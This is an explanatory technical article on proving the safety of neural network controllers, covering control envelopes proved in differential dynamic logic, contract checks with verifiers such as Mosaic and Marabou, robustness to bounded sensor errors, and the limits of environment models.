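In the rate of change of V, the terms coupling neighbouring variables cancel in pairs, leaving only negative squares. The time steps are short enough that V also falls from each step to the next. V is at most 0.09 at the start, so no variable ever exceeds 0.45 in magnitude. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, without dividing the state space into boxes, and the cancellation works for a chain of any length. A trained network has no such visible structure, so a solver usually has to search the state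 space piece by piece.

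## Proving the physics once and checking the network against a contract

People can often exploit the structure of a plant's equations, as in the last example, but rarely the structure of a network's weights. Some researchers therefore split the proof into two parts. They use a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, to show that any controller whose actions stay within certain limits keeps the plant safe for all time. They then use a network verifier to show that a given network stays within those limits.

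The limits form a control envelope, which states the allowed actions for each state. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the two parts as

ψ(N) and, for every f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f))).

Here N is the network, f is any controller, S is the surrounding software, W is the physical world and Φ is the safety property. The condition ψ is the contract between the two proofs. N doesn't appear in the second part, so that part still holds after the engineer retrains the network.

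For the small discrete-time loop, an envelope could allow an action u in state x whenever |1.2x + u| is at most 2. Any controller that obeys it keeps the state between −2 and 2 forever. At x = 2 the controller must push back by at least 0.4, while at x = 0 any push up to 0.5 is allowed. Checking the clipped controller against this envelope is the same as the step query in the proof by induction, so the envelope adds nothing here. Separating the physics from the network check helps when the plant moves continuously, because the theorem prover can turn the whole motion between two decisions into a condition on the action.

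### Plants written as programs

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a language for statements about programs that contain differential equations. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce it with a car on a line. The controller sets the car's velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds, and the position p must stay positive. One round of the loop is

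v := \*; ?(p + T·v > 0); t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}.

The first command gives v an arbitrary value, and the test after the question mark discards every value that fails it. These two commands are the envelope. The part in braces is the plant, where p′ is the rate of change of p. It lets the car move for any length of time up to T. The safety claim is

T > 0 and p > 0 → [(round)\*] p > 0,

where the star repeats the round any number of times and the square brackets mean "after every possible run".

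The proof is by induction, with p > 0 as the invariant. The velocity is constant within a round, so the car's lowest position in that round is either its starting position, p, or its final position, which is at worst p + T·v. Both are positive. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, checks the argument. The result covers infinitely many controllers, any number of rounds and irregular timing.

### From the envelope to a query about the network

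VerSAILLE, a method that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed, connects such a proof to a network. An existing technique called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the chosen action. For the car, the main condition is p + T·v⁺ > 0, where v⁺ is the velocity that the network picks. The network has to satisfy it only within the invariant, because the loop never leaves the invariant. The verifier therefore searches for a position with

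p > 0 and p + T·v⁺ ≤ 0.

If the solver returns UNSAT, the closed loop is safe for unlimited time, even though the query is open-loop and contains no differential equation. Teuber and colleagues prove this for a wide class of networks by describing the network as a dL program and showing that, within the invariant, the program does only what the envelope allows.

In a contract check, a SAT answer shows that the network can leave the envelope but not that a crash follows, so it proves less than a SAT answer from a bounded check of the closed loop.

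Realistic contracts are harder to check than this one. In their cruise-control example, a car approaches another that drives at constant speed. Let d be the distance between them, v the closing speed and B the strongest braking. The invariant requires d to be positive and at least v²/(2B), the distance needed to brake. The controller may hold its speed only if enough distance will remain after another T seconds:

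d − T·v > v²/(2B).

With B = 100 and T = 0.1, the values in their tests, a car at d = 5 and v = 25 has a braking distance of 3.125, so it is still inside the invariant. Holding that speed for time T would reduce d to 2.5, which is less than the braking distance, so the car has to brake now. The contract is nonlinear because of the v² term, and it mixes "and" with "or" in ways that standard network verifiers don't accept.

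### Mosaic

Teuber and colleagues' second contribution, Mosaic, breaks such a contract into queries that standard verifiers can handle.

1. It adds straight-edged approximations of every nonlinear condition and keeps the original conditions alongside them. With B = 100 and v between 0 and 100, for example, d ≥ v²/(2B) certainly holds if v is at most 50 and d is at least 12.5, or if v is above 50 and d is at least 50.
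2. A SAT solver divides the input space into regions that don't overlap, and collects all the unsafe outputs for each region into one query. The verifier then analyses each region once, however many unsafe outputs belong to it.
3. The verifier, nnenum, answers these linear queries. If it finds violations, it returns every piece of the input space that contains one and on which the network is linear.
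4. On each such piece, a single linear formula replaces the network. The SMT solver Z3 then checks whether the piece violates the original nonlinear contract or only the approximation.

The last step makes the method complete. The SMT problem stays manageable because its formula needs only as many variables as the network has inputs. In the worst case, running time still grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs and doubly exponentially with the number of inputs.

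The second step matters most when a contract has many cases. For one collision-avoidance network, expanding the contract naively could give up to 39 trillion combinations of conditions, while Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries.

Teuber and colleagues' program, N3V, found that a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 ReLUs violated its contract on about 3% of inputs, and simulations starting from these inputs ended in crashes. They retrained the network in two rounds, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions that N3V had found. The retrained network passed everywhere except at distances below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over. N3V took 87 seconds to check the original network and 124 seconds to check the retrained one. None of six general-purpose solvers, including Z3 and dReal, settled either query.

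They also tried four closed-loop tools on 0.009% of the same states. Only NNV succeeded, taking 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second. The comparison favours N3V because it starts from a finished proof about the plant.

### Collision avoidance

In their main test, Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, the same task as in the VerticalCAS benchmark. There is one network for each previous advisory other than clear of conflict, and each has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues could reuse an envelope that Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had already proved for this task in dL. The intruder flies level, up to 8,000 feet above or below the ownship, and 6 to 40 seconds remain before a near mid-air collision.

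| Previous advisory | Result | Time in hours | Regions with violations | Minutes to first violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | proved | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | proved | 0.28 | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | refuted | 5.45 | 49,428 | 2 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | refuted | 5.18 | 34,658 | 5 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | refuted | 4.05 | 5,360 | 58 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | refuted | 4.89 | 11,323 | 22 |
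| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | refuted | 3.66 | 5,259 | 83 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | refuted | 4.45 | 7,846 | 32 |

The speeds are minimums. The long times for the refuted networks come from listing every violation, since the first one usually turned up within an hour. The number of regions doesn't show how much of the input space is unsafe, because the regions differ in size.

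In one violation, the pilot is climbing as advised when the network orders a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later, although a different advisory would have kept them apart. The proof for "do not climb" needed the final SMT check because the approximations alone had produced false violations.

Both proofs cover only intruders in level flight, and Teuber and colleagues found collisions for the same two networks when the intruder climbs or descends. Like Jeannin and colleagues, they also left out the advisory "clear of conflict", which means no alert, so the proofs do not rule out a collision after the network wrongly issues it.

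Ordinary evaluation can miss unsafe behavior. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and the airship flew for 30,000 simulated time steps without crashing. N3V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occur when the simulator draws the wind at random.

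Prebet and colleagues proved an envelope for a car that follows another on a motorway, where the car in front may brake as hard as it can at any moment. The verifier refuted both networks they trained, in 3.6 and 1.9 hours. They report 538 crashes for the first network in the simulator's default setting. They had noticed that the simulator's usual "brake" action only lowers a target speed, so a car driving at 10 with a target of 20 gets a new target of 15 and accelerates. Checking a controller against the contract isn't useful if its actions have a different meaning from those in the proof, so they trained their networks with another action setting.

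### Vehicle and a certified dosing controller

In VerSAILLE, one program checks the physics and another checks the network. Daggitt and colleagues, who include Teuber, object that only a pen-and-paper argument connects the two results. They extend Vehicle, a language in which the engineer writes the contract once. Vehicle translates the contract into a training objective, queries for Marabou and a statement for a general-purpose theorem prover, which can now be Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra. Supporting each prover took fewer than 1,000 lines of new code in the Vehicle compiler.

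Their common test is a car in a crosswind. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings, s and r, of the car's position across the road, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The contract requires

|network(s, r) + 2s − r| < 1.25

whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25. In all four provers, Daggitt and colleagues showed that a car with such a controller never leaves the road, provided that the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

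Vancomycert, the antibiotic controller from the first section, uses Vehicle for a plant that changes continuously. Sirman and colleagues model the concentration at time t after a dose D as

C(D, t) = D·k_a / (V_d·(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t)),

where k_a and k_e are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug and V_d is the blood volume. The concentration rises to a single peak and then falls. The contract is that the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose must not exceed the toxic limit.

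The proof is by induction over doses and assumes that the time between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak. Every earlier dose has therefore peaked by the time the network chooses a new one, so their combined contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most its own peak, so the total stays below the limit until the next decision, where the same argument applies.

The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so the network verifier doesn't have to handle the exponentials. With k_a = 3.5 and k_e = 4.5, values from Daggitt and colleagues' account of the same case, a dose D raises the concentration by at most about 0.32·D/V_d. This makes the contract linear, and Marabou proved it for a network with five inputs and hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs.

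Finding the contract and writing a Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines took considerable manual work. The proof holds for any patient with positive constants and k_a different from k_e. The Marabou check uses specific numbers, so a patient with different constants needs a new Marabou run but no new proof about the plant.

The theorem only rules out an overdose, so a network that gave almost no drug would also satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on data from 50 simulated patients but did not evaluate how well it treats patients. The total in the theorem counts only the doses the controller has given. Any drug already in the blood at the start influences the first dose but is missing from the total afterwards, so the theorem fits a patient who starts with none.

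Sirman and colleagues also had to split the contract at 99% of the toxic limit because of how Marabou handles strict inequalities. Above that level, the network must output less than a tiny amount, and the proof treats any output that small as zero dose.

Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so the final theorem is only as reliable as Marabou and the Vehicle compiler. Vehicle cannot yet use N3V, because N3V doesn't support the standard query format that Vehicle relies on. For now, an engineer has to choose between Vehicle's automatic link to a theorem prover and Mosaic's support for nonlinear contracts.

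### Finding an envelope that leaves room for a good controller

This approach first requires finding the envelope. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) note in *CESAR* that engineers are good at listing a plant's equations and possible actions but find it much harder to identify when each action is safe. Their program fills in these conditions automatically. It treats control as a game between a controller trying to stay safe and an environment trying to prevent it, and looks for the largest controlled invariant set.

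One example is a train that must stop before a point at distance d. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and it decides at least every T seconds. CESAR derives the invariant d > v²/(2B), and allows acceleration only if

d > v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/(2B).

At 20 metres per second, with A and B both 1 metre per second squared and T = 1 second, the train needs more than 200 metres to be safe and more than 241 metres to be allowed to accelerate. Between those distances, it must brake.

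This envelope is the best possible for a train with only these two actions, but a sensible network that can also coast would fail the check. Coasting for a second at 230 metres uses 20 metres and leaves 210, which is still enough to stop. The network would break the contract without putting the train at risk, so the engineer would have to add coasting to the model and derive a new envelope.

An envelope can also exclude safe states. In another of Kabra and colleagues' examples, a robot must get around a corner in a corridor, moving either left or down at constant speed. A proof limited to fallback plans that repeat one action forever covers only the vertical part of the corridor. Allowing one change of direction adds most of the horizontal part, provided the robot travels less than the corridor's width between decisions. Such searches rely on quantifier elimination, an algebraic procedure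 whose running time can grow doubly exponentially, which limits the size of plant CESAR can handle.

Envelopes can also come from reachable sets. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) shows that an envelope satisfies the safety specification in dL if it keeps the plant inside a robust control invariant set, a controlled invariant set that also withstands disturbances. Programs that compute such sets could therefore supply envelopes for plants that nobody has analysed by hand.

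If a network fails its contract, the engineer can still enforce the envelope while the system runs. Prebet and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A monitor checks each action and replaces a forbidden one with a fallback, such as full braking. A shield picks the action the network rates highest among those the envelope allows, which interferes less with what the network has learned. Either way, the network needs no proof, but the system must have a safe action in every state of the invariant, and the plant must behave as the model assumes.

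## Why the guarantee stops at a bounded perturbation

A control envelope relates the controller's action to the true state of the plant, but the controller acts on a sensor reading, which noise or an adversary can change. Proofs that allow for such changes always limit the size of the change to the perturbation radius ε (epsilon), the most that an adversary may add to or subtract from each input.

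### Local and global robustness

A network is locally robust at an input x if it makes the same decision for every input within ε of x. These inputs form a box centred at x with sides of length 2ε, and the solver searches the box for an input that changes the decision. The adversary in this model knows the network and tampers with one reading, which the engineer has chosen in advance. For example, the small controller from the first section pushes to the left at every reading above 0, so the direction of its push at x = 0.3 is robust for any ε below 0.3.

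Global robustness covers every pair of nearby inputs in a region, so the adversary chooses the starting input as well as the perturbation. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as globally robust if any two inputs in the region that differ by at most ε give outputs that differ by at most δ. It gives the example of an adaptive cruise control, whose actions should not change drastically between two similar situations.

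To check global robustness with a solver, Katz and colleagues encode two copies of the network and constrain their inputs to be within ε of each other. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer confined to a small box. In 2017 they could prove the property only for small networks.

This definition allows the output to change slightly. Requiring the same decision for every pair of nearby inputs would rule out every network that ever changes its decision, because such a network has inputs arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of a decision boundary. The small controller meets the looser definition because changing its reading by ε never changes its action by more than ε.

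### A large enough change should alter the decision

At x = 0.3, the small controller fails the local test once ε reaches 0.4, because the perturbed reading can then be −0.1, which makes the controller push to the right. That push is correct for a pole that leans the other way. Any useful controller must respond differently to opposite leans, so beyond some radius the robustness property is false and no solver can prove it.

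If an image's pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier that was robust at this radius on every image would therefore have to give every image the label it gives the grey one.

Katz and colleagues tested local robustness on one ACAS Xu network, at five arbitrary points and five radii. The table shows three of the points, with times in seconds.

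| Radius | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | proved, 57 | proved, 1 | proved, 6 |
| 0.025 | proved, 609 | proved, 53 | proved, 221 |
| 0.05 | violated, 24 | proved, 99 | proved, 1,331 |
| 0.075 | violated, 239 | proved, 436 | proved, 4,344 |
| 0.1 | violated, 135 | proved, 863 | proved, 14,560 |

Point 2 was also robust at all five radii, and point 4 stopped being robust at a radius between 0.025 and 0.05. Each of the five inputs spans a range of about 1 on the networks' scale, so a change of 0.1 corresponds to 36 degrees in an angle or about 6,000 feet in distance. If an intruder's position shifts by 36 degrees, a different turn may well be appropriate. The violations at point 1 therefore don't show that the network is wrong there, and Katz and colleagues note that someone has to set an acceptable radius for each point individually.

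A proof of robustness doesn't show that the network's decision is right. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would be robust at every point and every radius.

### The cost of a larger radius

The network is robust at point 5 for all five radii, but the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1. Wider input ranges leave more ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU loosens the bounds or requires a split. Fukuda and colleagues measured a similar effect by varying how many inputs the adversary may change. They ran 45 global robustness queries for each setting, using two copies of a handwritten-digit recognition network with 2,068 ReLUs in total.

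| Share of inputs that may change | Average number of unstable ReLUs | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| one eighth | 17 | 41 |
| one quarter | 36 | 40 |
| one half | 83 | 35 |
| all | 406 | 24 |

The tool SABRE bounds the difference between the two copies at every node, which gives a tighter bound for the small controller. Suppose two readings differ by d, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Bounding each copy separately only shows that both actions are between −0.5 and 0.5, so they could differ by as much as 1. But a ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so at each of the two ReLUs, the copies' outputs differ by an amount between 0 and d. With plain intervals, each of these differences lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the actions can differ by at most 0.2.

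SABRE tightens such bounds by splitting on the sign of a difference. If d is positive, both ReLU differences lie between 0 and 0.1, so subtracting one from the other gives a value between −0.1 and 0.1. The negative case is symmetric, so one split gives the exact answer. In larger networks these splits may not remove all of the error, and the method is incomplete.

On ACAS Xu with ε = 0.1 and a limit of seven minutes per query, a single bounding pass settled 42 of 230 queries, and SABRE's splits settled another 67. For a classifier of small colour photographs, the two stages together settled 33 of 158. Each photograph query covers only a box around one image, where every pixel can change by at most 12/256 of its range, so these queries are local even though they are called global.

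Another way to make global robustness achievable is to ignore uncertain decisions. A classifier's confidence is its highest score after the scores are converted into percentages that add up to 100. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) introduced an automated method for verifying this version of global robustness. The method runs Marabou on a network combined with a copy of itself, and it worked on networks with up to 15 ReLUs and two to five outputs.

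*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster tool, TwoSafe, which also tracks the difference between two copies of the network. They applied it to an ACAS Xu network with input changes of up to ε = 0.001, about a third of a degree or 60 feet. The input region covers every angle and heading but only narrow ranges of distance and speed. TwoSafe took 182 seconds to prove that no such change alters a decision made with at least 99% confidence. At 70% confidence it took 6,742 seconds, and at 60% it did not finish within two hours. At 60% it did prove a weaker property, under which a changed decision is a violation only if the network is confident both before and after the change.

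When a property concerns pairs of inputs, splitting the region can miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut. For example, if a program cuts the range from −1 to 1 at 0 and checks each half separately, it never examines the pair −0.0004 and 0.0004. TwoSafe therefore makes the two parts overlap slightly.

For image classifiers, the radii in current use are still tiny. Even in this range, the certified accuracy of the certified-training networks in the 2026 competition was little more than half as high at 8/255 as at 2/255. Ladner and colleagues also list two networks that sort photographs into 200 classes, with 41% and 42% of the test images classified correctly. The verifier proved robustness at 1/255 for about 28%.

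Running time explains only a small part of that loss. The narrower network classifies 13.4% of the test images correctly but without a proof, and the verifier timed out on only 2.4%. It therefore found real violations for at least 11% of the images. A change of 1/255 is invisible to a person and does not change the correct answer, so these violations are faults in the network that a faster solver would not remove.

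### Gaps between the checked inputs

A proof of local robustness covers one box around one sample input. Checking a thousand sample inputs covers a thousand boxes, and the network may behave differently anywhere between them.

Closing the gaps with more boxes is rarely practical. For an ACAS Xu network with ε = 0.01, each box has sides of 0.02, so covering the whole input space takes 50 boxes along each of the five inputs, or about 310 million in total. At one second per box, the fastest time in the table above, this would take ten years on one machine. With ε = 0.1 it takes only 3,125 boxes, but each may need minutes or hours, and many would contain points where the advisory should change.

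For a small colour photograph with 3,072 inputs and a radius of 2/255, covering every possible input would take about 10^5548 boxes. Most of these boxes contain only noise that no camera would record, but nobody has a precise description of the rest. Researchers therefore report the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. This share estimates how often a proof would succeed on new images from the same source, but there is no guarantee for a particular new image until the verifier has run on it.

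### Changes that do not fit in a box

A box lets every pixel vary slightly and independently of the others. This fits an adversary who edits the image file, but many physical changes fall outside the box. Brightening a photograph by a tenth of the pixel range changes every pixel by about 25/255, more than twelve times the 2/255 radius. A sticker completely changes only a few pixels. If the camera moves so that an edge shifts by one pixel, some pixels can go from black to white.

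A box large enough to contain these changes would reach the limit at 0.5, where every image can become grey. An engineer can instead describe the change itself. Uniform brightening needs only one variable, which the query adds to every pixel. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 784 possible positions on an image of 32 by 32, and a separate query for each position can let the 75 colour values under the patch take any value. The resulting proofs cover only the change described, so the patch queries do not cover a larger patch or a shadow.

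MetaRoom, one of the competition's benchmarks, concerns camera movement indoors. Its designers used a detailed 3D scan to calculate how each pixel changes as the camera moves or turns. Ladner and colleagues quote radii of a hundredth of a millimetre for movement and 0.00025 degrees for rotation. The movement has only one dimension, but the verifier's query is a box bounded by each pixel's lowest and highest values. The box therefore includes many images that no camera position produces, and the verifier has to prove the property for those as well.

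In another benchmark, an image generator feeds a digit classifier, so the verifier can search over slants of the digit instead of a box of pixel values. But the proof then depends on how well the generator imitates real images.

### Falsified readings in the closed loop

In a closed loop, an adversary can falsify every reading, and each wrong action changes the states that follow. Requiring local robustness at every state would be stricter than necessary. The small controller isn't robust at x = 0, where the slightest error reverses its push, but this does no harm because a reading near 0 produces only a weak push and the pole is almost upright.

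The proof by induction can include the adversary directly. Let I be the candidate set and e the sensor error. The step condition becomes

for every x in I and every e with |e| ≤ ε, f(x, π(x + e)) is in I.

The original condition covered every state x but did not include measurement error. For the small loop with candidate invariant |x| ≤ 2, the solver now searches for values satisfying |x| ≤ 2, |e| ≤ ε, u = π(x + e), x' = 1.2x + u and |x'| > 2. The query has one more variable, e, and no additional ReLUs. An UNSAT answer proves that a state starting within |x| ≤ 2 stays there indefinitely, even if an adversary who knows the true state and the network's weights picks a new error of size at most ε at every step.

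The worst case is x = 2 with a reading that is too low. Without a push the next state would be 2.4, so the controller has to push back by at least 0.4, and it does so whenever the reading is at least 0.4. The set |x| ≤ 2 is therefore inductive for sensor errors up to exactly 1.6. With an error of 1.7, the controller can read x = 2 as 0.3 and push back by only 0.3, so the next state is 2.1, which is outside the set.

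This counterexample shows that the set |x| ≤ 2 is not inductive, but it does not show that the loop is unsafe. The larger set |x| ≤ 2.2 is inductive when ε = 1.7. At x = 2.2 the lowest possible reading is 0.5, which produces the full push, and the next state is 2.14. The set |x| ≤ c stays inductive for errors up to 0.8c for any c from 1 to 2.5, so the loop is safe for errors up to 2.0.

With an error of 2.1, the adversary can make the system unsafe. If the state starts at x = 1, the controller reads −1.1 and pushes the wrong way, which takes the state to 1.7. The next two states are 2.44 and 2.588, and the lean keeps growing until it passes 3 on the twelfth step.

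The loop tolerates such large sensor errors because the controller already pushes as hard as it can at a reading of 0.5, so it responds the same way to a lean of 2 whether the sensor reads 2 or 0.6. It tolerates much less disturbance to the plant's motion: the set |x| ≤ 2 withstands only 0.1 per step, and |x| ≤ 2.5 withstands none, even though it tolerates a sensor error of 2.0.

No other controller that uses only the current reading could do much better. If the error can be as large as 2.09, a reading of 0 may come from x = 2.09 or from x = −2.09. Without a push, |x| exceeds 2.5 on the next step from either state, and any push that helps one makes the other worse. A safety proof for such a controller therefore has to assume some bound on the sensor error, however good the solver is.

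### Aircraft and rovers that misjudge their position

Many controllers receive a state estimate that another network computes from camera images. *From Points to Sets* (2026) counts an action as safe only if it is safe for every state consistent with the uncertainty, and criticises earlier methods for checking only the best estimate.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this requirement to whole runs. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backward in time over a grid of states. For each state, it computes how close to failure the worst sequence of errors and disturbances can bring the system. The method covers a fixed length of time, and its accuracy depends on the grid.

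Lin and colleagues first studied an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. A network estimates its position and heading from images, and a simple formula turns these into a steering command. They measured the network's errors on simulated test images and asked how large the errors could be before the aircraft might leave the runway. Starting on the centre line, the aircraft is safe for 20 seconds under error bounds that cover 99.68% of the test errors. With bounds that cover 99.7%, the worst-case errors take it off the runway. They found other steering settings that remain safe under those bounds.

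The remaining 0.32% is about one in 300 test images. The guarantee does not apply to a run that contains such an image, although a single large error would not necessarily take the aircraft off the runway.

In the second case, a neural controller drives a rover around obstacles in the dark at 1 metre per second. The rover's position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second along each axis until it switches on its headlights. Alpha-beta-CROWN took about 30 minutes to bound the controller's action for all estimates consistent with each state and time, on a grid of 100 million points. The reachability calculation then took 20 seconds and covered 5 seconds of driving. Lin and colleagues used the results to work out how long the rover can safely drive without lights from each state.

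Random testing was much less reliable. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every grid state, using the conventional controller that the network had learned to imitate. The simulations missed many states from which worst-case errors cause a collision.

They also compared their grid method with the reachable-set tool NNV 2.0 on a controller with two layers of 128 ReLUs and position errors of up to half a metre. NNV's estimate of the unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as theirs after half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds. Both estimates are meant to contain every unsafe state, so the larger one includes more safe states. However, the grid method is practical only for plants with few state variables, such as the rover, which has three.

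The verifier can also run while the system operates. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, consider an adversary who alters the camera images of a taxiing aircraft by up to 0.021 per pixel. Without protection, such an attack can make the aircraft violate its safety limits. Their filter does the following at every step:

1. It uses bound propagation to find the range of state estimates for all images within ε of the one received.
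2. It widens this range by the estimator's known error, so that the range contains the true state.
3. It keeps the controller's steering command if the command is safe for every state in the range. Otherwise it picks the command with the best worst case.

In the test, the filter kept the aircraft on the runway and took 0.032 seconds per step, while the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. Because the verifier runs on each image as it arrives, it doesn't have to cover all possible images in advance.

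Rober and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the system safe indefinitely if the attack is small enough. Whenever the filter intervenes, the states at risk must all be near the edge of the safe set and require steering in the same direction. This condition can fail for the same reason that the small loop fails at 2.09. The program has to check the condition at every step because some images are easier to attack than others.

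### Covering the whole operating range

For controllers with few inputs, the solver can often take the entire operating range as its input set instead of small boxes around sample points, so no part of the range goes unchecked. The step query for the small loop does this, as do the safety certificates in the competition that cover a whole bounded state space.

Verifying a property over a whole input region has become practical for networks the size of ACAS Xu. Reluplex timed out on property 7, which covers every angle and heading, but the three leading verifiers of 2026 all resolved it. They split the region only where their bounds are too loose, so they don't need to check 310 million equal boxes. Such properties also specify which advisories are acceptable in a region, so the network may change its advisory where it should.

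A proof over the whole input range doesn't need a radius around sample points, but it still needs a bound on how far sensor readings can be from the true state. If a sensor can report anything, the controller can respond correctly to the reported state while the plant is in a different one.

Some networks with many inputs also allow proofs over their full input range. Athavale and colleagues tested a network with 500 ReLUs, trained with a penalty on large weights, that recognises activities such as walking or standing from 561 sensor values. With every input free to take any value from −1 to 1, TwoSafe proved in 1.4 seconds that no change of up to 0.001 alters a decision made with at least 60% confidence. For changes of up to 0.01, the proof needed a confidence threshold of 99% and took 2.5 seconds. At 60%, TwoSafe found two inputs within 0.01 of each other that the network confidently assigns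 to different activities.

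## Why the guarantee stops at the modelled environment

A limit on sensor error is only one of the assumptions behind a closed-loop proof. Every such proof shows that if the plant obeys certain equations and disturbances stay within certain limits, then the system stays safe. The solver can't check whether the equations describe the real plant, because they come from measurements and engineering judgement.

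In the small loop, suppose the sensor is perfect but the lean grows by a factor a that differs from the modelled 1.2. The worst case for the set |x| ≤ 2 is still x = 2, where the next state is 2a − 0.5. The set remains inductive up to a = 1.25, where the modelled factor is 4% too low. At a = 1.3, where it is 8% too low, x = 2 leads to 2.1, which is outside the set, so the proof no longer holds.

The system may still be safe when the proof fails. With a = 1.3, the smaller set |x| ≤ 1.5 is inductive and contains all the starting states. Such a set exists for every factor from 1.2 up to 1.5. At 1.6 no such set exists, and a pole that starts at x = 1 passes 3 on the sixth step.

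### What a model leaves out

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, list common reasons why a real system departs from its model. Parts fail, sensors are inaccurate and disturbances act on the motors. Engineers also simplify the physics, or assume too much about other agents, to keep the proof manageable. This is often sensible, since a proof about a simple model is more useful than a failed attempt on a detailed one. Daggitt and colleagues, for example, model a car in a crosswind as moving in discrete jumps, although they note that continuous equations would describe it better.

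Wear changes the plant after the proof is finished. Suppose the motor in the small loop ages and delivers only part of the push the controller commands. At x = 2 the pole needs a push of at least 0.4, so |x| ≤ 2 remains inductive as long as the motor delivers at least 80% of each commanded push. Below 80%, the proof no longer applies, even though the network is unchanged.

The equations let each action take effect at once, so delay is easy to overlook. If every action arrives one step late, the pole moves for the first step without any push. The controller can normally recover from any lean below 2.5. With the delay, the lean must still be below 2.5 after that first step, so the starting lean must be below 2.5/1.2, or about 2.08. A run from x = 1 stays safe but never settles, because the late pushes overshoot and keep the pole swinging by about 0.5 to either side.

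Other agents make their own decisions. In their aircraft study, Bak and Tran assumed an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A model can instead allow another agent any behaviour within limits, as in the motorway proof, where the car in front may brake hard at any moment. The controller must then leave enough room for hard braking even when the driver in front is careful.

Perception is the hardest of these to model. Equations can describe where a runway lies relative to a camera, but not every shadow or skid mark the camera might record. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of requiring a network to recognise every image of a car five metres ahead. This requirement has no precise mathematical form because the image also depends on the weather, the look of the car and everything else on the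 road.

### A generative network in place of the camera

One response is to train a second network that produces the images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a Cessna that taxis at 5 metres per second and steers by a wing-mounted camera. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.)

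They used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The method had four steps:

1. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and reduced each to the 8 by 16 grey pixels that the controller reads.
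2. They trained a generator that receives the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent variables. The latent variables stand for whatever else can change the image, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.
3. They trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate this generator, because most verifiers could not handle the original's layers.
4. They connected the small generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

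They then divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to bound the steering angle over all values of the latent variables, and the equations of motion to find the cells the aircraft could reach next. From any starting position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there indefinitely. A separate check showed that it never leaves the runway on the way, but the result was inconclusive when the aircraft starts near an edge and points outwards.

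The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. When Sydney Katz and colleagues tried a different way of training the small generator, it learned to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would not have covered any image with a dash. They rejected it and introduced a coverage test, which searches for the closest image the generator can produce to each training image. The test can reveal gaps of this kind, but it compares the generator only with images from the same simulator and the same stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. They also cut the range of the latent variables by a fifth because the generator drew strange artefacts near the ends of that range. This made the images more realistic but reduced the set that the proof covers.

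Cai and colleagues extended the approach to a car that must brake before it hits an obstacle. They attached the equations of motion to the combined network and chained several steps together, which preserves the connection between state and action. They could not settle 38% of the starting conditions. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all of them by combining random tests with forward and backward analysis. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

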